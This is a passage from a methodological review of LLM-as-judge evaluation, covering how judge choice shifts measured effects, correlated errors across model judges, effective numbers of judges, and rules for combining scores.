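The 24 tests are the study's preregistered contrasts, chosen before the main run. Each one tests whether one kind of pressure raised a model's score on the matching measure, for example whether affection from the user raised its attachment score. The totals of 22 and 12 differ by 10, which is also the number of disagreements, so every disagreement was over an effect that was significant with Claude Sonnet 4's scores but not with GPT-5.2's.

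With GPT-5.2's scores, the estimated effects for both Claude models were negative for all three kinds of pressure. Five of these six effects were reversals, out of seven in total; the effect of dependency on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already negative with Claude Sonnet 4's scores. Affection, for example, appeared to make the Claude models slightly more encouraging when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but less encouraging when GPT-5.2 was. The one-sided tests could only detect increases, so the study did not establish that any of the negative effects was real. It did show that the evidence for about half of the positive effects depended on the choice of judge.

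The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings. The ratio between the highest and lowest averages fell from 7.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.4 with GPT-5.2, but a ratio can fall without the scores moving closer together. Claude Sonnet 4's averages ran from 0.14 to 0.99, and adding half a point to both would cut the ratio to 2.3 while leaving the difference at 0.85. If GPT-5.2 nearly always gave the higher score, the gaps in the earlier table put its averages at about 0.70 and 1.66, slightly further apart than Claude Sonnet 4's. A ratio of scores is meaningful only if 0 means the behaviour is absent, and these judges disagreed on what deserved a 0.

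### How a raised floor changes an effect

Suppose a chatbot gives four replies in a control conversation and four under pressure. Judge A scores the replies using the whole scale from 0 to 3. Judge B gives the same scores, except that it gives a 1 wherever A gives a 0.

| Example | A's control scores | A's scores under pressure | Effect for A | Effect for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 − 0.25 = +0.75 | 1.25 − 1.00 = +0.25 |
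| Second | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 − 0.50 = +0.50 | 1.00 − 1.25 = −0.25 |

In the first example, the raised floor removes two thirds of the effect. In the second, it reverses the effect, although the judges never rank two replies in opposite orders. Three replies moved from 0 to 1 under pressure, a change that appears only in judge A's scores. The fourth moved from 2 to 1, which appears in both judges' scores.

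A simple identity shows when this will happen. Let g be judge B's score for a conversation minus judge A's. Then

effect for B − effect for A = (average g under pressure) − (average g in control).

If the average gap between the judges is the same in both conditions, it cancels out and both judges' scores give the same effect. In the second example, the gap is 0.75 in the control conversation and 0 under pressure, so B's effect is 0.75 lower.

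The same calculation can be done roughly for CoMPASS. The gap between the judges was 0.92 in the control conversations and about 0.68 over all conversations, so it must have been about 0.62 under pressure. This difference of 0.3 points is subtracted from the average effect, which was only about 0.36 by Claude Sonnet 4's scores. Across models, the gap varied by only 0.2 points, from 0.56 to 0.76, while the highest and lowest averages were 0.85 points apart. This is why the judges agreed on the ranking but not on many of the effects.

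The main tests used the Mann–Whitney method, which depends only on how the conversations rank. Adding a constant to all of GPT-5.2's scores, or compressing its conversation averages without changing their order, would not have changed any verdict. The verdicts changed because the judges ordered a model's conversations differently. Raising the 0s on individual replies can change that order once the replies are averaged. The correlations within models capture part of this problem, so Singh and colleagues' conclusion that rank correlation cannot capture it is true only of the pooled correlation.

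The team suspects that the raised floor came from a rubric clause under which routine empathy towards a distressed user scored 1 instead of 0. The clause was meant for the dependency signals, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to all seven signals. When the team tried narrower wording, the judges' rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80 for dependency and from 0.55 to 0.52 for anthropomorphism. These results don't settle whether the clause was responsible, because the narrower wording could have lowered the floor without improving the rank correlation.

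The labels on the scale suggest another explanation. A chatbot that explains computer science to a student who has shown no attachment is neither setting a boundary nor reinforcing anything, so "neutral" is a sensible grade. If the same chatbot later turns down a declaration of love, its score falls to 0. On this reading, a negative effect means the model resisted the pressure, and we would expect to see it in the Claude models, which resisted most. Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, may have given 0 in both situations. No human graders scored the conversations, so the study cannot show which judge applied the rubric as intended.

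### When differences in scale cancel

In an experiment on teams of AI agents, judges agreed even less on absolute scores, but this affected the main result much less. For *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had two teams of models write a business report about each of 43 laptops. Both teams had the same models in the same roles, but one team's manager could send work back for revision, while the other's could only comment. Five judges then scored all 86 reports from 1 to 5 for clarity and usefulness.

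Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for usefulness, mainly because GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 3.86, while the other judges' averages ranged from 4.44 to 4.68. This gap is at least six times the effect the study found, which was 0.09 points in favour of the teams without managerial authority. The gap did little harm because the study subtracted one report's score from the other's for each laptop, and GPT-5.4 scored both reports lower.

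| Judge | Difference in clarity | Difference in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.04 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| GLM-5 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

All five judges scored the teams without managerial authority higher on usefulness, and the result stayed significant no matter which judge was left out. The result for clarity was weaker. GPT-5.4 scored the teams with managerial authority slightly higher, and leaving out any one of the three judges with the largest differences raised the p-value above 0.05. Subtraction had corrected for GPT-5.4's generally lower scores, but not for its disagreement with the other judges about which reports were clearer.

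Removing GPT-5.4 raised alpha only to 0.26 and 0.34, so severity was not the only reason it was low. The team therefore correlated the judges' differences across the 43 laptops, as Cochran did across 13 questions. The correlation between two judges averaged 0.29 for both clarity and usefulness. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five such judges would have a reliability of about 0.67, so the panel gives only a moderately reliable answer about any one laptop.

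Agachan and colleagues call this correlation the most informative measure of agreement for their design, but it measures only whether the judges agree about which laptops show a larger advantage for one type of team. Their main test is for an advantage on average. If the true advantage were identical for every laptop, the judges' differences would vary only through noise and would not correlate, even if every judge found the same average advantage. The five average differences in the table are therefore more relevant to the main test.

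Some differences in scale between judges affect a comparison more than others. Suppose one judge's scores equal a constant a plus b times the other judge's scores, with b above zero. When two conditions are compared, a cancels and the effect is multiplied by b. If b is 0.5, the effect in points is half as large but has the same sign. A t-test gives the same result because the noise is also halved. This compression matters for claims about the size of an effect, but not for claims about its existence or direction.

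Compression is more serious when it affects only part of the scale, because the two conditions may fall in different parts of the scale. A ceiling has the same effect as a floor. In the agent-team experiment, 98% of the scores for how actionable the recommendations were came in at 4.9 or above, so the judges could hardly have found a difference in actionability.

Judges can also disagree about the size of an effect because they score the baseline differently. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tests whether a language model can make code recovered from a compiled program easier to read. A model judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of raw and refined code. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, and each preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. They scored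 the refined code similarly, and almost all of their disagreement was about the raw code. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study cannot establish which of them was right about the baseline.

For verdicts of pass or fail, Schultzberg derives how much a judge's errors distort an effect. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If both are the same for the old and new versions of a product, then

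observed effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true improvement of 2 percentage points appears as 1.7. But suppose 65% of the new version's outputs are good, and the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.87 on them, perhaps because it marks down their style. The judge then wrongly fails an additional 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 percentage points of the new outputs. The observed effect is 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 percentage points, so a real improvement looks like a small decline.

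### Averages of systems and single answers

High agreement on a ranking of systems is also weak evidence that judges agree on single answers. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from exams for Brazilian judges. Four model judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 using the official marking rubrics. The team then ranked the models by their average score from each judge. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.984 across the four rankings, equivalent to an average Spearman's correlation of 0.98 between pairs of judges.

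Each average covers 74 questions, so most of the disagreement about single answers cancels out. The models' averages had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Suppose that a judge's scores for one model's answers vary around that model's average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that this variation is completely unrelated from one judge to another. The correlation between two judges' scores would then be

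- for single answers: 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36
- for averages of 74 answers: 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²/74) = 0.98

These imaginary judges would have no agreement at all about which of a model's answers were better, yet their rankings would match as closely as those in *Magis-Bench*. The real judges probably agreed much more about individual answers, since they had detailed rubrics. But *Magis-Bench* reports agreement only for the rankings, which can't show how far to trust the score of one exam answer.

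In two benchmarks that report both, agreement between judges was clearly higher on rankings than on single verdicts. In *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests whether models follow several instructions at once over a conversation, three judges' rankings of 14 models correlated at 0.97 to 0.98, but Cohen's kappa for single verdicts was 0.53 to 0.64. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants go usefully beyond what the user asked for, rankings correlated at 0.64 to 0.89 and kappa was 0.35 to 0.46.

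Disagreement about single answers does not always average out. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges regrade 4,000 comparisons on which people had already voted. The judges' kappas with the human votes were between 0.05 and 0.30. For two judges, most of this disagreement cancelled out, and their rankings of the nine systems had a Kendall's correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders) of 0.89 with the human ranking. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was only 0.17. It strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, and Anand showed that more data cannot remove this kind of preference.

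The *Magis-Bench* rankings were also easier to reproduce because the models' average scores varied so widely, from 1.82 to 6.97. The judges disagreed about two of the best models.

| Judge | GPT-5.1's average | Gemini 2.5 Pro's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.06 | 5.77 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.60 | 6.37 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.49 | 6.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.75 | 5.91 | −0.16 |

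The four judges split two to two on which of these two models is better, so the choice between them depends on which judge is used. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the overall concordance of 0.984 does not show the split.

Differences in the judges' severity also affect the paper's finding that even the best model scored less than 70% of the maximum. That model averaged 6.97 out of 10 across the four judges. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 6.45 and 6.69, but the two Gemini judges gave it 7.29 and 7.43. With either Gemini model as the only judge, the paper would have found that the best model scored above 70%.

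### Measuring agreement on the quantity the study tests

Researchers should therefore calculate agreement on the quantity that supports their conclusion. A study with several kinds of conclusion needs several measures of agreement.

| Conclusion | What to compare between judges | Effect of a constant gap between judges |
|---|---|---|
| One system is better than another | The difference between the two systems' averages | None |
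| A change raised a system's score | The effect within that system | None, if the gap is the same before and after |
| The change helped more on some items than others | The differences for each item | None, if the gap is the same before and after |
| One system scores three times as high as another | The ratio of the averages | Can be large |
| A system passes a fixed mark | The share of items, or the average, above the mark | Can be large |
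| One answer by a system is better than another | Scores for single answers from that system | None |

The most direct way to check an effect is to calculate g for each conversation or item and compare its average in the two conditions. A confidence interval for the difference between those averages shows how much the effect could depend on the judge. When the same item appears in both conditions, as in the agent-team experiment, the interval should use the paired differences.

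Counting how often both judges find a significant result is a cruder check. One judge's p-value may be 0.04 and the other's 0.06 even though their estimated effects are almost identical. Both judges may also find a significant effect but give very different estimates of its size. In CoMPASS, the judges' verdicts differed in 10 of 24 cases, which is informative mainly because their estimates were in opposite directions in 7 of those 10.

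## Does agreement between judges show that they are right?

Two judges can agree on the quantity a study tests and both be wrong. Agreement is strong evidence of accuracy when judges make mistakes independently, because they then seldom make the same mistake on the same item. Model judges often make the same mistakes. In one test, nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

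### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting agreement rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it applies to majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters are independent and competent, meaning right more often than wrong. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine, and is almost never wrong with a large enough panel.

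Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on an item doesn't make another judge more likely to get it wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated". They proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

To measure dependence, researchers mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate two judges' marks across the items. Write φ for this error correlation and p for the judges' accuracy, assuming it is the same for both. Then

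- chance that both are right = p² + φp(1 − p)
- chance that both are wrong = (1 − p)² + φp(1 − p)

The table shows this for two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts. The correlation of 0.39 is the average in Kohli's nine-judge study, and 0.56 is the average for three frontier models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

| Accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
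|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 70% | 0.39 | 74% | 77% |
| 92% | 0 | 85% | 99% |
| 92% | 0.56 | 94% | 95% |

Correlated errors make judges agree more often, but they also make that agreement weaker evidence that the judges are right. In this example, agreement rises from 85% of items to 94%, and the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong rises from under 1% to about 5%.

### The effective number of judges

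The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones. Suppose k judges have the same error rate and an average error correlation of φ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, the variance of the panel's average error is (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

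With two judges and an error correlation φ of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges, m, is 2/1.39, or 1.44. The second judge therefore adds less than half of what an independent one would. Adding more judges with the same error correlation cannot raise m above 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

The Spearman–Brown formula has a denominator of the same form, but it assumes that everything the judges' scores have in common reflects real differences between items. Correlation between the scores therefore raises the estimated reliability of their average, even when that correlation comes from shared errors, which reduce the effective number of judges.

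### The nine-judge study

Kohli tested nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common of these as correct.

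| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy expected from independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |

On MNLI, the main set, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than majority verdicts on the other 681 items, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

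Some of the shared errors reflect ambiguous sentences. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of these fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 clear items. The judges also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" wrongly. This accounted for about half of the 51 items they all got wrong, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

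Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.17. The simulated people could not influence each other, so their correlation came entirely from some items being more contested than others. The models' correlations were at least twice as high on every set.

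Using different companies' models helped very little. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The least correlated pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. By the formula, the most correlated pair would have an effective number of 1.25 and the least correlated pair 1.72, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models come from different companies.

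Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy. A method that used the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

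### What 32 judges are worth

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same three tasks to 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's formula, the panel was equivalent to 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges, slightly fewer than for the panel of nine. That implies average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine.

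This count treats every verdict as either right or wrong. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a judge that picks the second label gets no more credit than one that picks the third. Li, Yu and Li therefore also compared the split of the judges' votes with the split of the people's. On MNLI, one randomly chosen person's label had an expected squared distance of about 0.45 from the split among all 100 people, and the average of m people's labels would have an expected squared distance of 0.45/m. The squared distance for the 32 judges' votes was 0.197, so the panel matched the split among people about as well as 2.3 people would (0.45/0.197).

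A third count is the number of people whose labels would be as varied as the judges' departures from the human split.

| What the count matches | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Closeness to the split of human opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of departures from that split | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The panel was as varied as four to six people but reproduced human opinion only as well as two to four. Judges can differ from people in many different ways without those differences cancelling out. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore say what it matches. All three counts are far below 32, and Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding unlimited similar judges would raise the second row only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

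Choosing different judges worked better than adding more. Li, Yu and Li examined every possible panel of five and of seven on the three tasks and on a set of online comments rated for toxicity. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and looked for the best replacement of one or two members. In all eight cases, the best replacement increased the panel's variety by 25% to 56% and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the ones they added ranked between 15th and 32nd.

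The strong models were redundant because they made the same mistakes. But the accuracy gains are small, at most 11 items in 1,000, and probably overstated, because Li, Yu and Li chose each panel from thousands of candidates and measured its accuracy on the same items they used to choose it. Choosing a panel this way also requires trusted labels, so a team can't find a good partner for its judge just by picking a weak model.

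### Stronger models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It covers models answering questions and rating résumés, and then applies the results to judging. Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among the 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

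Shared errors distort a judge's scores predictably. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, it overrated less accurate models because it marked the wrong answers they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A second judge with the same wrong answers would agree with the first on both mistakes.

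Hossain and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and correlation among judges, using 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
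| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority. An effective number describes how much the judges' errors overlap, and a few good judges whose errors overlap can be more accurate together than many poor judges whose errors don't.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. One reason this might hold for judges is that very good ones get all the easy items right, so their remaining errors fall on the few items that mislead everyone. Wrong reference labels can also make judges' errors look correlated. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges each err on 6% of items, independently of each other. Both will seem to fail on most of the mislabelled items, and their measured error correlation will be about 0.29.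 Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed. But they ran this check on ten judges built from small models that were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels matter much less at that error rate. The true correlation between frontier judges may therefore be lower than 0.56.

Even an accurate average correlation can hide a serious problem. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a subgroup of judges with strong position bias failed together on up to 20% of the pairs. The majority was then right on only 79% of the pairs with the strongest agreement. Although its verdicts had become worse, the panel looked more independent, because the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The failure was artificial,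 so the experiment does not show how often this happens.

Shared errors also matter for significance tests. Ten judges grading 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes are not independent. On one part of RewardBench, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated votes as independent, and in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

### Judges that repeat the same bias

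A judge can also agree with itself and be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two consistent but position-biased judges in about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Running either judge again would produce nearly the same bias.

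Two judges can agree because they share a bias. Suppose a team shuffles the order of the answers for each item but shows both judges the same order. If both judges always choose the first answer, they will agree on every item. Each system will win about half the time, so Cohen's kappa will be 1, although neither judge has compared the answers. Running every comparison in both orders exposes this bias. A shared preference for a confident tone or a familiar style is harder to expose, because there may be no simple way to reverse it.

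A judge that is accurate on one task may not be accurate on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

### Why agreement alone cannot settle it

For two equally accurate judges giving yes-or-no verdicts,

agreement rate = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ).

The team observes the agreement rate but doesn't know p or φ, and many combinations of the two give the same rate. Each pair of judges in the next table agrees on 82% of items. If each option is correct half the time, each pair also has a kappa of 0.64.

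| Accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 99% |
| 80% | 0.44 | 87% |
| 70% | 0.57 | 74% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 62% |

If two judges agree on 82% of items, their accuracies can't differ by more than 18 percentage points. Agreement this high also rules out a lot of independent noise or very different standards. At least one judge must be wrong on each of the other 18% of items, so their average accuracy can't be above 91%. But agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, since both judges could be wrong on every item where they agree.

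The same problem affects the ICC. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the item's true quality, an error that all judges share and an error of its own, with variances σ²_q, σ²_b and σ²_e. If the three parts are unrelated,

ICC(C,1) = (σ²_q + σ²_b) / (σ²_q + σ²_b + σ²_e).

The ICC counts the variance from true quality and the variance from shared error together, so a high ICC could come from either. Suppose the ICC is 0.80 and each judge's independent error has a variance of 0.2. If true quality has a variance of 0.8 and there is no shared error, one judge's scores would correlate at 0.89 with true quality. If true quality has a variance of 0.2 and shared error 0.6, the correlation would be 0.45. Averaging more such judges would raise the first correlation towards 1, but the second only towards 0.50.

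With a third judge, a team can estimate each judge's accuracy without any human labels if the judges' errors are independent. Three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent numbers. That is enough to solve for the seven unknowns: each judge's accuracy on good answers and on bad ones, and the share of answers that are good. Medical researchers use this approach, called latent class analysis, to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists.

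Estimating judges' accuracy from their votes with a latent class model fails for the same reason that agreement does, because judges' errors may not be independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different diagnostic tests often measure the same biomarker, and that ignoring the resulting dependence can bias the estimates of accuracy. Allowing for the dependence adds unknowns, and Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer. When Kohli estimated judges' error rates from their MNLI votes in a similar way, the combined verdicts were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote.

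Newer methods try to use more information than the votes. *JABER* (2026) is a quality-control method that estimates whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a lasting bias, updating both estimates as new judgments arrive. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tested a risk score on items where at least 80% of judges agreed. Across five benchmarks, the score separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than the alternatives. So it may be possible to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers, but the researchers still needed those answers to test the score.

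### Comparing judges with people

With human labels, a team can compare agreement among judges, among people, and between the two groups. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* for 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by five models and three people. The first three columns of figures are average Pearson correlations between pairs of individual raters.

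| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person correlation after correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the people agreed with each other. If both groups had been responding to the same quality, a judge and a person should also have agreed at about 0.36. The last column estimates how closely the average of many such judges would match the average of many such people. It uses Spearman's correction for attenuation, with the judge-judge and person-person correlations as the reliabilities. The estimate for linguistic acceptability is only 0.58, so the judges had a good deal in common that the people did not share. The estimate is 0.83 for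 task quality, which measures whether the answer met requirements that a reader can check.

People can share errors too, and these raters did not agree closely. Human labels may also reflect something other than the quality they are meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges designed to ignore that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge's agreement with people is therefore more convincing when a team also reports how well a judge could match the labels while ignoring the quality.

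Mukherjee and colleagues used graded scores, but most of the evidence on correlated errors comes from tasks in which a judge picks a label or the better of two answers. Kohli cautions that the correlation may be different for open-ended writing or code review. Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, asking 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

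Both figures probably overstate the models' shared errors. A mistake in a human rating affects the measured error of every model compared with it, and a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction. Having several people rate each item reduces the problem for ratings. A team that uses two judges to score essays or conversations has to measure the error correlation on its own material. In Kohli's study, the effective number stabilized once the sample reached 200 to 300 labelled items.

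## Is a combined score better than the best single judge's?

Averaging two judges' scores can be less accurate than using the better judge alone, because the average includes the weaker judge's errors. Whether averaging helps depends on how accurate each judge is and how strongly their errors correlate.

### When an average beats the better judge

Call the difference between a judge's score and the item's true quality the judge's error, and suppose each judge's errors average zero. Let e₁ and e₂ be the standard deviations of the two judges' errors, with judge 1 the more accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. The error of the equal average then has the variance

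(e₁² + e₂² + 2ρe₁e₂) / 4.

The average beats judge 1 when this is less than e₁², which means

e₂² + 2ρe₁e₂ < 3e₁².

Solving for the ratio of the two errors gives

e₂/e₁ < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Largest e₂/e₁ at which averaging helps | Error of the average if both judges are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.71 × e₁ |
| 0.4 | 1.38 | 0.84 × e₁ |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.95 × e₁ |

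If two judges' errors are independent, averaging their scores beats using the better judge alone as long as the weaker judge's typical error is less than 73% larger. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to 11%, and averaging with an equally accurate second judge reduces the typical error by only 5%.

A team that knows the sizes of the errors can do better with unequal weights. The best weight for judge 1 is

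w = (e₂² − ρe₁e₂) / (e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂),

with the rest going to judge 2. Suppose e₁ is 1, e₂ is 1.5 and ρ is 0.4. The equal average has an error of 1.05, which is worse than judge 1 alone. Weights of 0.80 and 0.20 bring the error down to 0.96. Once ρ reaches e₁/e₂, or 0.67 in this example, the weaker judge deserves no positive weight at all. Estimating these weights requires trusted human scores.

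### Bias and spread

Averaging does much less to reduce bias. If one judge's errors average b₁ and the other's average b₂, the bias of the combined score is (b₁ + b₂)/2, regardless of how correlated the errors are. If both judges score a point too high, their average is also a point too high, and adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't change that. Averaging an unbiased judge with one that scores two points too high also gives a score that is a point too high. The average is less biased than the less biased judge only if the two biases have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the size of the smaller.

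An equal average doesn't give the judges equal influence if one spreads its scores more widely. Suppose judge A gives two answers a 9 and a 5, while judge B gives them a 7 and an 8. The averages are 8 and 6.5, so A's preference wins even if a one-point gap in B's scores reflects the same difference in quality as a four-point gap in A's. Across a larger set of answers, if A's scores have a standard deviation of 2, B's have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.5, the average correlates at 0.98 with A's scores but only 0.65 with B's. A's greater influence is useful if A is the better judge but harmful if A is merely erratic. A team that wants to choose the weights deliberately has to align the scales before averaging.

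### A second judge or a second run?

Another run of the same judge costs about as much as one run of a similar second judge, but it reduces a different part of the error. Divide a judge's error variance into a part that all the judges share (σ²_c), a stable part of the judge's own (σ²_o), and a part that changes from run to run (σ²_r). For k equally accurate judges with n runs each,

error variance of the average = σ²_c + σ²_o/k + σ²_r/(kn).

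If the three parts are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Design | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1.00 |
| One judge, two runs | 0.85 |
| One judge, very many runs | 0.70 |
| Two judges, one run each | 0.70 |
| Two judges, very many runs each | 0.55 |

Averaging in a second call halves the random part of the error variance, whether the call goes to the same judge or a different one. Only a different judge also halves the stable part that is specific to each judge, and neither option reduces the errors that the judges share. A second judge is therefore the better choice if it is about as accurate as the first. If it is much weaker, running the better judge again is safer.

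How much repeated runs help also depends on how consistent the judge is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Decider gave identical verdicts on every item in two runs a few minutes apart, so averaging those runs would not have helped. In the same paper, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items, which leaves some noise to average out.

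### Rules for accepting an answer

When judges decide whether to accept an answer, the rule for combining their verdicts matters as much as the number of judges. With two judges, a team can average the scores and apply a pass mark, require both to accept, accept if either does, or send split verdicts to a third judge. If the judges give only pass or fail, the average is 0, ½ or 1, so applying a pass mark is the same as either requiring both to accept or accepting if one does.

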